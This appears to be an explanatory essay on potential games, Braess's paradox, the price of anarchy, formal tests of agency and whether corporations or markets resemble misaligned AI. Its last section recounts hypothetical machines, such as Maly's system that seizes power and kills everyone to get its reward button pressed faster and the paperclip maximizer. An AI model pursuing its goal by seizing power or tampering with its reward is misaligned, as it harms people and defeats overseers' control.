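The lake is harder to control than a marble in a bowl because the farmers search for ways around a rule. A ridge stops the marble, but Flint imagines a robot that lifts a ball over such barriers. Suppose the farmers, faced with the $300 fine, discover a hidden pipe that costs $100 a month and that no inspector will find. Dumping in secret now gains each of them $199, so they all stop using their filters again. They install the pipes because it is profitable, though from the shore it might look as though the lake had found a way around the rule. If a pipe cost $400 a month, the farmers would leave the filters on, while a robot built to keep the lake dirty would still buy the pipes if it had the money.

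## Games whose players jointly maximize a single function

Yudkowsky's bits and Dovetail's ordering both depend on a ranking of outcomes that somebody has to choose. In potential games, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996, the players' payoffs determine a ranking, and anyone who knows the payoffs can work it out before the first move. These games provide the most exact sense in which competitors can optimize something none of them wants.

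### How the potential works

A potential function gives a number to every outcome of a game, meaning every combination of the players' choices. In an exact potential game, whenever one player changes a choice and the others keep theirs, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

Φ(after) − Φ(before) = *u*(after) − *u*(before)

Here *u* is the payoff of whoever moved, and Φ is the same function for all players. If Ann makes a move that gains her $5, Φ rises by 5. If Bob then makes a move that gains him $2, Φ rises by 2, even if his move costs Ann $100.

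Each player changes strategy only to raise its own payoff, but every such change also raises Φ. If the game has a finite number of outcomes, Φ can't rise forever, so the changes stop at an equilibrium, where no player can raise Φ by changing strategy alone. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) explains that a potential game has the same equilibria as a game in which every player's payoff is Φ. The players end up where a team trying to maximize Φ might, although none of them needs to know that Φ exists.

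Players who each try to raise their own payoff may settle at a local maximum of the potential function that is below its highest value. Suppose two scientists each get 2 if both use strict methods, 1 if both use lax ones, and nothing if their methods differ. The potential function here equals the payoff they share. If both use lax methods, they stay at 1, because either would get nothing by switching alone. The players "maximize" the function only in the sense that none of them can raise it alone.

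### The potential of the fish farms

On Alexander's lake, disconnecting a filter gains its owner $299 whatever the other farmers do. If *k* farms have no filter, the potential is:

Φ = 299*k*

Each disconnected filter raises the potential by 299 and lowers the farms' joint profit by $700, so the two functions rank the outcomes in opposite orders, and the potential peaks where joint profit is zero. Together, the farmers maximize a function that each of them would prefer to keep low. A fine of *F* dollars per disconnected filter changes the potential to (299 − *F*)*k*, where *k* is the number of disconnected filters, so a fine above $299 cleans the lake.

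The potential and joint profit can differ so much because a farmer's income has two parts. He gets $299 if he dumps, and whether or not he dumps, he also gets $700 minus a dollar for every other farm that does. Candogan and colleagues call the second part nonstrategic because it depends only on other players' choices. Nonstrategic amounts can't affect anyone's decision, so they don't appear in the potential, but on the lake they include all the harm that farmers do to each other.

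If each farm's waste instead fed the fish on all the other farms and earned each of them an extra dollar, disconnecting a filter would still gain its owner $299, the potential would still be 299*k*, and everyone would still dump. But each farm would now earn $1,998 a month, the most it could earn under any arrangement. Candogan and colleagues prove more generally that one can change only the nonstrategic part of a game so that its equilibria in which players don't randomize are exactly the outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody doing worse. So knowing that competitors maximize some function is not enough to tell whether competition hurts them.

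### Braess's roads

The mathematician Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that a new road can slow down every driver. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers make the same trip. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide road, and the southern route has another bridge and wide road in the opposite order. A wide road takes 45 minutes however many drivers use it, and a bridge takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a bridge and 45 on a wide road, or 65 minutes in all.

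The council then builds a free one-way link, so short that it takes no time, from the far end of the northern bridge to the near end of the southern one. A driver can now cross both bridges and skip the wide roads. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a bridge takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes a wide road takes, so everyone crosses both bridges. The trip now takes 80 minutes, and anyone who went back to an old route would take 85.

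Drivers want less time, so it is easier to turn the potential upside down and let each selfish move lower it. A bridge with *n* drivers contributes this many minutes:

(1 + 2 + … + *n*)/100 = *n*(*n* + 1)/200

Each driver on a wide road contributes 45 to the potential. When a driver leaves a bridge, the sum loses its last term, *n*/100, which is the time he was spending there. When he joins another road, the sum gains the time he will spend on that one. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as his own travel time. Total travel time on the bridge is *n* × *n*/100, almost twice its contribution to the potential, because all *n* drivers spend *n*/100 minutes there.

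| Arrangement | Potential, in minutes | Total travel time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the link | 220,020 | 260,000 |
| 500 drivers use the link, and the rest split evenly | 208,148 | 258,750 |
| Everyone uses the link | 160,040 | 320,000 |

The second arrangement has the lowest total travel time, but selfish drivers go on to the third, where the potential is lowest. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, credit Martin Beckmann and colleagues with noticing that selfish traffic minimizes a function of this kind. The function leaves out the delay each driver causes for the others. If drivers had to pay for that delay, their selfish choices would minimize total travel time. In this example, a toll worth 22.5 minutes on each bridge is enough. About 500 drivers then use the link, and the average trip takes a little under 65 minutes.

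The paradox also has a mechanical version. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a weight hanging from two springs joined by a taut string, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise. The same equations describe this device and the road network, with force in place of traffic and length in place of delay, so a system can settle at the minimum of a function even if nothing in it makes choices.

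### The price of anarchy

In a road network, the price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest total possible. Roughgarden and Tardos take the name from the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou. With the link open, the price of anarchy is 320,000/258,750, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it can't exceed 4/3 in a road network of any size if each road's delay is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

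Their proof starts from the equilibrium and removes half the traffic from every road. Let a road's delay be *ax* + *b* when its traffic is *x*, so that its total travel time is *ax*² + *bx*. Halving *x* cuts the first term to a quarter and the second to a half, so the remaining drivers still spend at least a quarter of the original total. They are also following the best possible routes for that many drivers. After the halving, adding a little traffic to a road increases total travel time at the rate 2*a*(*x*/2) + *b*, which equals *ax* + *b*, the road's delay at the original equilibrium. Returning the other half of the drivers by any routes must therefore add at least half of the original total. So every arrangement of the full traffic has a total travel time of at least three quarters of the equilibrium total.

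An example with two roads reaches this limit. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour multiplied by the fraction of drivers who use it. Everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it, but splitting the drivers evenly between the roads would reduce the average to 45 minutes.

The bound depends on delays growing slowly with traffic. If the second road's delay is the tenth power of the fraction using it, everyone still takes it and spends an hour there. Sending 21 percent of the drivers to the other road would cut the average to 17 minutes. As the power increases, the price of anarchy grows without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos show that even then, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would spend on the best possible routes. The bound also requires many small players. When each driver is a noticeable share of the traffic, the worst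 ratio for linear delays rises to 2.5.

Selfish drivers can also produce the lowest possible total travel time. If every delay is proportional to traffic, with no fixed part, the potential is half of total travel time, so drivers who minimize one also minimize the other. On the fish farms' lake, competition eliminates the entire $700,000 that cooperation would earn. In both cases the players jointly optimize a potential, and the damage depends on how closely that potential matches what people care about.

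### A market with two sellers

In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, the economist Margaret Slade (1994) asked the same question about industries with a few large firms. A monopolist maximizes its profit, and a perfectly competitive market behaves as if someone were maximizing social welfare. Slade worked out when a few selfish firms behave as if a single agent were maximizing what she called a "fictitious" objective function.

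Take two firms that bottle water at $10 a crate and sell it at a price, in dollars, of 100 minus the total number of crates. If they sell *q*₁ and *q*₂ crates, the potential is:

Φ = 90(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*₁² − *q*₂² − *q*₁*q*₂

The potential peaks when each firm sells 30 crates. The firms' combined profit would be highest if they sold 45 in total, and the combined gain to firms and buyers would be highest at 90. Under competition they sell 60, which is worse for the firms than a cartel but better for their customers. Comparing a potential with welfare therefore requires specifying whose welfare.

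### Games that go in circles

Many games have no potential. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and loses a dollar if they don't. If both start with heads, the second player gains $2 by switching to tails. The first then gains $2 by switching to tails too, the second gains $2 by returning to heads, and the first gains $2 by doing the same. These four moves bring the players back to two heads, so a potential would have to rise by 8 and also return to its starting value, which is impossible. Players who take turns improving their own positions repeat this cycle forever. Rock-paper-scissors produces similar cycles.

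Candogan and colleagues show that any finite game splits in exactly one way into a nonstrategic part, a potential part, and a part they call harmonic, which contains only circular incentives. Matching pennies and ordinary rock-paper-scissors have no potential part. Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, for example where beating rock scores more than beating paper, has both a potential part and a harmonic part. Games without a potential part almost never have an equilibrium in which players make definite choices, but they always have one in which every player chooses among their options at random with equal probabilities.

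Having an exact potential is a strict condition for a game to meet. In a game with ten players who have two options each, it takes 5,120 numbers to record what every player would gain by switching in every situation. By Candogan and colleagues' count of dimensions, if the game has a potential, only 1,023 of these numbers can vary freely, and they determine the rest. Real payoffs aren't random, so this fraction doesn't measure how many real competitions have a potential. But it does mean that anyone who assumes competition in general maximizes something needs to justify the assumption.

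Players' adjustments may still converge in games that fall between potential games and harmonic games. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) studies when this happens, using a measure of how close a game is to having a potential. The measure is zero for a harmonic game.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated his fundamental theorem of natural selection, that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. If this were true of average fitness in every population, selection would always increase the same function. In game terms, according to *The Complexity of Genetic Diversity* (2014), the players' total welfare would itself be the potential function.

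The theorem does hold for the firms that grew by 5 and 4 percent a year. When the two groups are the same size, the variance of their growth rates is 0.000025. Under the replicator equation, average growth then rises at a rate equal to that variance, or 0.0025 percentage points a year, as the faster group takes over. But Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, explains that this equality holds for average fitness only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness is constant. Often a type's fitness depends on how common the types are, which biologists call frequency dependence.

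In the lake example, suppose that dumping farms replace ten filtering ones, so their number rises from 500 to 510. Dumping farms earn $300 more than filtering ones, so this shift by itself would raise average income by $3. But the extra waste costs every farm $10, so the average falls by $7. George Price, whose equation separates selection from changes within firms, argued in 1972 that Fisher had meant his theorem to describe only the first effect. On that reading the theorem is correct, but it leaves out the $10 loss.

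Selection can raise average fitness for a while and then lower it again. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give a model with two types. Suppose, for example, that one type leaves 9 offspring, and the other leaves 10 when it is rare but only 8 when it is universal, perhaps because it feeds in a rich patch that gets crowded. As the second type spreads, average fitness rises from 9 to a peak of 9.125, when a quarter of the animals belong to that type. The type still has an advantage, so it keeps spreading until it makes up half the population. Both types then leave 9 offspring, so the average is back at 9. The patch fills up for the same reason as the faster of the two roads did, since no animal's success reflects the crowding it causes for the rest.

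Selection in this model increases a function other than average fitness. With three types, there may be no such function, because each type can beat one of the others and lose to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Baez proves that the variance in fitness measures how fast the mix of types is changing, whether or not average fitness rises.

*The purpose of adaptation* defends Fisher's theorem as a foundation for the view that organisms will appear designed to maximize their own fitness. This view is compatible with all of these examples. Each farm on the lake, for example, may look well designed for making money while the farms' average income falls to zero.

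### A test for claims about competition

To check a claim that a competition optimizes for something, an analyst first lists the players, their options and what each player gets from every combination of choices. The analyst then examines loops of four moves by two players, in which the first changes a choice, the second changes one, the first changes back and the second changes back. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains and losses sum to zero around every such loop, whatever the other players are doing. If every sum is zero, adding up the movers' gains and losses along a path from any starting outcome gives the potential. If every mover gains in some loop, the game also has no function that always rises when a player makes a profitable move.

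Finally, find where the potential peaks and compare welfare there with welfare elsewhere, for a named group of people.

An arms race can pass or fail this test, depending on what the countries are racing for. Suppose two countries can each build up to a hundred missiles at $1 billion apiece, and each values a lead at $3 billion per missile and counts a deficit as a loss at the same rate. Building one more missile then gains a country $2 billion, whatever its rival does. The sums around each loop are zero, and the potential, in billions of dollars, is twice the total number of missiles, so it peaks when both countries have a hundred. At that point neither country leads and together they have spent $200 billion, so it makes sense to say that this race maximizes missiles at the expense of both countries.

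In another version, one country chooses whether to build bombers or missiles, and the other chooses which of them to defend against. The attacker wants to build whatever its rival can't stop, and the defender wants to match the attacker's choice, so their incentives are those of matching pennies. The two countries may spend just as much, replacing one system with another every few years, but there is no single function that all this spending increases.

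## Whether a competitive process is an agent

If we know which function a competition increases, we can often predict where it will end up, just as we can predict where a marble will settle from the shape of the bowl. Saying that the competition pursues a goal is a stronger claim. A system may move toward a state, and return to it after a disturbance as Flint's definition requires, only because of how its surroundings are arranged. A system that pursues that state as a goal should also change its actions when the old ones no longer lead there.

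### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out how its parts will behave under the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. People who play chess against a computer usually take the intentional stance and assume that it is trying to win, because calculating its moves from physics would take far too long.

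Dennett thought people had good reason to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helped them predict it. By that standard, the owners of the fish farms plainly want money. The lake as a whole is a harder case. "The lake wants dirty water" also gives the right prediction as long as nobody imposes a fine, and Dennett's standard doesn't specify in how many different circumstances a description has to predict correctly. Later researchers have tried to make the standard exact.

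### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that blocks a pipe may stop the water completely, but it isn't an agent, because it would do nothing different in a wider pipe.

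The main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is usually on the right, and the mouse slips the opposite way only one time in four, so it heads right. If it slipped three times in four, a mouse that had learned this would head left in order to end up on the right. In a further experiment, the mouse's position would no longer affect whether it got cheese. The mouse would then stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

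The individual owners pass this test, but the lake fails it if dirty water is the supposed goal. Suppose a new fish feed makes raw waste harmless, while the filters start to discharge something that fouls the water. An agent that wanted the water dirty would now run the filters. The farmers would still leave them off, because running one costs $300 a month, and the lake would become clean.

A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to programs that learn by trial and error. Once training has ended and the program is fixed, it generally fails their test for agency because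 it would not adapt to such a change, but the training process passes because it would.

Selection among firms resembles the training process. If commuters began buying bread in the evening, bakers who rise at three would lose their advantage, and after some years bakers who rise later might replace them, even if no baker changed her habits. A street of inflexible bakers could therefore pass the test, if the system is taken to include years of openings and closures. But the goal would be whatever keeps a bakery in business, and baking early would have been only a means to that.

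### A predictive measure

That proviso is a weakness of the test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test requires a modeller to separate ordinary events, such as one morning's opening time, from the lasting rules behind them, and that the definition doesn't determine which is which. The paper shows that essentially the same mouse counts as an agent when the diagram includes the rules as separate variables, but not when it leaves them out.

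One proposed measure is closer to Dennett's idea. Under it, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal helps to predict its behaviour. For each level of success a system could have at a proposed goal, the measure takes the behaviour that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible, and uses it as a prediction of what the system will do. The score is how much better the best of these predictions is than a random guess.

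Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives it an 80 percent chance of doing so, and the score in bits is:

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that wanders at random scores zero, and so does any system that can't affect the outcome. Systems tend to score lower on easy goals than on hard ones, because many kinds of behaviour would achieve an easy goal by accident.

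With no fine, all thousand farms on the lake dump their waste, so the goal "as much waste as possible" gets the maximum score of 1,000 bits. The measure gives the same score to a system that reliably does the opposite of the proposed goal, so this goal would also score 1,000 bits under a permanent $300 fine, when every farm runs its filter. If the fine applies in half the periods studied, and each period is long enough for every owner to react, the score falls to zero, because treating waste as the lake's goal no longer helps to predict whether any farm is filtering. The lake's potential function, which takes account of the fine, still scores 1,000 bits as a goal.

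The score for waste collapses only because the data include periods with and without the fine. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which the system was observed. They suggest that deliberately changing those conditions might separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit the data.

### When a group acts as one agent

A market might have a goal that no firm in it has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define collective agency in a way that allows for this. They compare a detailed model, in which each member of a group acts separately, with a simpler model, in which one actor pursues one goal. Fixed rules translate states of the detailed model, and changes to it, into states of the simpler model and changes to it. One can make a change in the detailed model, work out what the members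 do and translate the result, or translate the change first and then work out what the single actor does. The group is a collective agent if both methods give the same result for every change the rules cover.

The first example is actor-critic learning, a common way of training AI systems. One component, the actor, chooses whichever action the other component, the critic, scores highest. The critic's only objective is to predict reward accurately. A restaurant could work the same way. The cook makes whichever dish the taster predicts the most diners will like, and the taster is paid only for accurate forecasts. Suppose 80 percent of diners would like the soup and 60 percent the stew. The taster reports these figures and the cook makes soup. If tastes change and only 30 percent would like the soup, the taster revises the forecast and the cook switches to stew. A single cook who wanted to please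 as many diners as possible would have made the same choices.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match is exact in a simple version of actor-critic learning with one decision. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the one-agent description, partly because treating only the critic as an agent leads to the wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its objective, yet together they maximize it. So the fact that no firm has the goal attributed to a market isn't enough to show that the market isn't an agent.

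Sharing a goal isn't enough to make two players a collective agent either. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players in the same position as the two scientists discussed earlier, who can get stuck with lax methods because neither gains by switching alone. A single actor would choose only strict methods, so the two scientists are not a collective agent, even though they have the same goal. They would be a collective agent if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt.

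The definition needs a condition that excludes trivial cases. If something values all outcomes equally, every choice is as good as any other, so any behaviour is rational. Even a rock can be described as an agent of this kind, and its behaviour could never prove the description wrong, because the description rules nothing out. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if changes in the rules governing the rest of the system can change how the agent responds to the same information.

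They also prove, in Proposition 16, that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member ever changes the rule it follows, whatever happens to the rules governing everything else. The proof also requires that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the translation between them never merges different things the group might observe. The result holds because the members follow the same rules in any two arrangements of their surroundings, so they respond to the same observations in the same way, and the translation can't create a difference. For example, describing a row of traffic lights on fixed timers as one actor doesn't make it a non-trivial agent. The result doesn't settle whether markets are non-trivial agents, because firms do change their policies when prices change.

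To measure how well one-agent descriptions work, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and every citizen gains from their own country's pollution but suffers from the world total. They reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium among all 1,000. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into the preferences of five imaginary actors, one per country, and tested the predictions on 500 new cases against a baseline that predicted no change.

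| Voting method | Baseline error | Error when each country is one actor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under the VCG mechanism, payments give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly, and each country picks the level with the highest total benefit to its citizens. The researchers knew in advance that this would make each country an exact collective agent, so the 95.0 percent is mostly evidence that the network learned the translation. The result for median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. Under a random dictator, the preferences of one randomly drawn citizen decide each time, so no single set of preferences describes the country across draws.

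The simulation supports the idea that a procedure for combining preferences can make a group behave like an agent. But the five countries compete over shared pollution as separate actors, and no voting procedure combines their preferences.

### A market that cuts safety

The following example applies Jørgensen and colleagues' definition to an invented market, because they don't test any market. Ten manufacturers each decide whether to run an annual safety test, which costs $3 million and brings in $1 million in extra sales. Each firm that skips the test costs each of the other nine $0.5 million in lost public trust. A firm that tests loses $2 million overall but saves the others a total of $4.5 million, so no firm tests, and all are worse off than if they all did.

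The table compares what the ten firms do with what a single actor in charge of all of them would do under each of three possible goals. Under the third goal, which is the market's potential function, each test counts only for what it adds to the income of the firm that runs it.

| Situation | What the ten firms do | Goal: as little testing as possible | Goal: highest combined profit | Goal: private gains from testing |
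|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | None test | None | All | None |
| Buyers pay $4 million extra per tested firm | All test | None | All | All |
| An insurer pays each firm $5 million, but only if all ten test | None or all, depending on how they start | None | All | None |

The same market that cut safety raises it once testing becomes profitable, so low safety is not its goal. Maximizing the industry's combined profit is not its goal either, since a single actor with that goal would run the tests from the beginning.

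The third goal does better because a single actor maximizing it would act as the firms do under any flat payment or fine, apart from exact ties. For changes of that kind, the market meets the definition of a non-trivial collective agent. This supports people who call markets agents, but they usually want to claim more. Like the lake's potential function, this goal leaves out the harm that firms do to others, and a regulator can reverse the result by changing one payment.

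Treating the competition as an agent also fails in the case of the insurer's offer. If no firm is testing, none will start, because the first to do so would lose $2 million. If all ten are testing, they will all continue, because a firm that stopped would save $3 million but lose $6 million. The outcome therefore depends on where the firms start, whereas one actor in charge of all ten would choose whichever outcome served its goal better, regardless of the starting point. In competitions whose incentives go in circles, such as the choice between bombers and missiles, there is no potential function to serve as a goal.

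Suppose also that the government charges each firm a licence fee of $2 million and that a lobbyist could get it abolished for $15 million. An actor who cared about all ten firms would hire the lobbyist, because together they would save $20 million, but no firm acting alone would pay $15 million to save $2 million. If each firm paid $1.5 million to a trade association, the association would hire the lobbyist. The industry would then act more like an agent, because the firms had stopped competing on that point.

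The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a more demanding standard in *Group Agency* (2011). As Jørgensen and colleagues summarize it, a group can be an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both, even when its members don't share beliefs or desires. The trade association could qualify because it has market reports, adopted policies and a committee that compares the two. The market is a poor candidate. Its prices arguably represent how scarce things are, but only the firms and their customers have preferences about what happens, and nothing combines those preferences into a motive for the market as a whole.

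### How much depends on the observer

All these tests require someone to choose what to put in the model. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this choice can't be avoided. On the account it adopts, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to what it encounters. An observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system meets each of these conditions. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for ones that help with prediction. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof for later work.

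Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that measures of goal-directedness like MacDermott and colleagues' can't be objective, and that they show only how well a model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the goal of manufacturers that drop safety tests might be to cut tests, costs or whatever their customers can't see.

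Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections applies directly to competition. A model of one agent in an otherwise passive world doesn't work when two mice race for the same cheese, because the best move for each depends on the other's. Game theory can handle such cases, but it requires more assumptions, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations of many agents.

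These objections count against any claim to have settled what a market's goal is, but they don't make every description equally good. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing a frame by how well it predicts or explains, and predictions can fail. An observer who draws the boundary around the ten manufacturers sees an industry that drops its safety tests and resumes them when a regulator pays for them. Another, who includes the regulator, sees a larger system that corrects its own mistakes. The two may disagree about whether either system is an agent, but both would predict the wrong number of tests if they assumed that the system's goal was to have none.

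## Corporations and capitalism compared with AI

The ten manufacturers that skip safety tests each have a board, a budget and a profit target, but the market they form has none of these. Someone who calls capitalism a slow AI may mean that a firm is an agent with the wrong goal, or that the whole market is such an agent. Other writers deny that markets have goals, and compare them with AI because both process more information than any person could follow. Evidence about a firm's goals is weak evidence about a market's, yet in several well-known versions of the analogy the subject changes from one to the other within a few paragraphs.

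### The firm as a misaligned agent

A standard textbook definition of an agent covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) applies this definition to corporations, which have goals, make plans and spend money to carry them out. He considers a large corporation a separate agent from even its most powerful member, pointing to Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. List (2021) agrees that corporations, courts and states can be goal-directed agents over and above the people in them.

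The firing shows that Apple was more than Jobs, but not what Apple was trying to achieve. People usually say that a corporation's goal is profit, and American courts have partly agreed. In 1919 a Michigan court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against Craigslist's founders for protecting the company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. But Kuipers concludes that directors may still consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests, which leaves directors a lot of discretion.

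In *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, published on the site Quiet Babylon in 2013, Tim Maly compared firms with an imaginary machine whose goal is to have people press a button whenever it answers correctly. The machine behaves well until it has enough power to kill everyone and arrange for the button to be pressed much faster. Maly suggested that the pursuit of profit had long been close to, but not the same as, improving people's lives.

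The science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in December 2017 that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that a firm has to bring in revenue or fail, whatever it makes. He compared firms with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. But he attributes several goals to firms. He calls Tesla a battery maximizer, says that all firms maximize revenue, and says that Elon Musk's companies are structured to maximize shareholders' returns. The last two goals can conflict, since a carmaker that sells below cost can raise its revenue while its shareholders lose money. Stross concedes that existing firms have multiple agendas, including the wishes of whoever is in charge, whereas the paperclip maximizer is frightening because it has only one.

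In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published the same month, another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), discussed Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that such a machine lacked insight, the ability to judge whether its plan was a good idea, and that corporations lacked it too. He granted that the people who run corporations can presumably reflect, but argued that capitalism doesn't reward them for it. This is an argument about incentives, and it could be right even if no firm were an agent.

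Chiang also asked why Facebook didn't sell a version without advertisements, and answered that its goal was to show them. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), written by an economist, argued instead that Facebook probably didn't expect users to pay more than advertisers did. In 2023, after European courts and regulators restricted its use of personal data, the company began selling ad-free subscriptions in Europe. It behaved as if advertisements were a way to make money rather than its goal.

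### The market system as an agent

Maly moved from firms to capitalism, and asked whether it had "gone feral". In his story, an AI devoted to profit succeeded by inventing better products until it realized that it could reshape the planet instead. But such a shift could happen without anyone realizing it. If a dollar spent on lobbying starts to earn more than a dollar spent on research, each firm can see this in its own accounts, and the firms that shift their spending will grow. Maly admitted that he had put these thoughts together hastily and that they might not survive scrutiny.

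Stross made a similar argument about cars. He thought carmakers alone were not a pure paperclip maximizer, but that together with oil, road-building and insurance companies they formed a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem", which kills about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents. These industries benefit from each other's growth, but their interests also conflict. Insurers save money when cars crash less, and a carmaker can attract buyers with an engine that burns less of the oil companies' petrol. "Ecosystem" is a good word for such a group, since an ecosystem such as a forest can spread without having a goal.

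In 1993, Nick Land, who advised obedience to Gnon, described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, according to The New World. In Epoch Magazine's summary of his view, capitalism is a process that learns, mutates and intensifies itself, toward ends that nobody fully controls. Ordinary investment could explain much of this, since profits pay for machines that earn more profits. The claim is also hard to test, because almost any future is compatible with "ends that nobody fully controls." *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land, credits him with following real tendencies in capitalism but finds contradictions in his philosophy that cast doubt on capital's supposed break from human beings.

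### The market as an information processor

The statistician Cosma Shalizi had already tried to describe these systems without giving them goals. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he argued that the Singularity, a predicted moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, it turned markets and modern bureaucracies into vast systems for processing information, with an "implacable drive" to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too anthropomorphic for systems that aren't intelligent in the way people are.

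Finance gives companies listed on a stock exchange one reason to keep growing. According to an interview in Salon (2026), investors value a growing company's shares far above those of a company that has stopped growing. When growth stops, executives paid in shares lose money, and the company can no longer buy other firms with newly issued shares. Companies therefore keep trying to grow even if nobody wants capitalism as a whole to expand. This explanation doesn't cover government offices, which have no shares.

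Farrell and Shalizi (2023), in *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, extend the comparison to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people online had adopted as a symbol for these models. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), a longer version by the political scientist Henry Farrell, explains the comparison through prices. A carmaker needs to know what a battery costs, but not how anyone mines the lithium in it. The price condenses the knowledge of many people, much as a language model condenses what many people have written. Farrell argues that neither markets nor language models are intelligent or able to choose for themselves, though both show tendencies that no one intended.

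Condensing information also leaves some of it out. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi describe how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades. Buyers no longer had to inspect every load, but the owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. The price of fish from Alexander's lake leaves out the waste in much the same way. One can explain both harms by what the summary omits and who gains from the omission, without supposing that the market has goals.

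The essay is less convincing about AI. It calls it a "category error" to think that large models are becoming agents with motives of their own, and says that language models aren't optimizers, although optimizers adjust them during training. But people now run these models as agents. Noam Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a company founder who tells AI agents to research a market, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors, and then leaves them unsupervised. If such an agent tries another method when its first one fails, it meets behavioural tests of agency much better than a price does.

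### How firms differ from a superintelligence

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped found, goes through the abilities that could make an AI dangerous and identifies which ones corporations have. Because corporations consist of people, they can reason about any subject, plan ahead and deceive. They far surpass individuals at work they can divide among employees, so Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. At other work, they are about as good as their best employee. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its strongest Go player but would still have lost to the world champion.

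Asking more people for plans helps a corporation less and less. Suppose the quality of people's plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If people think independently, the best of ten plans averages 123, the best of a hundred 138, and the best of a thousand 149. The corporation's directors also have to recognize the best plan, which may take almost as much skill as inventing it.

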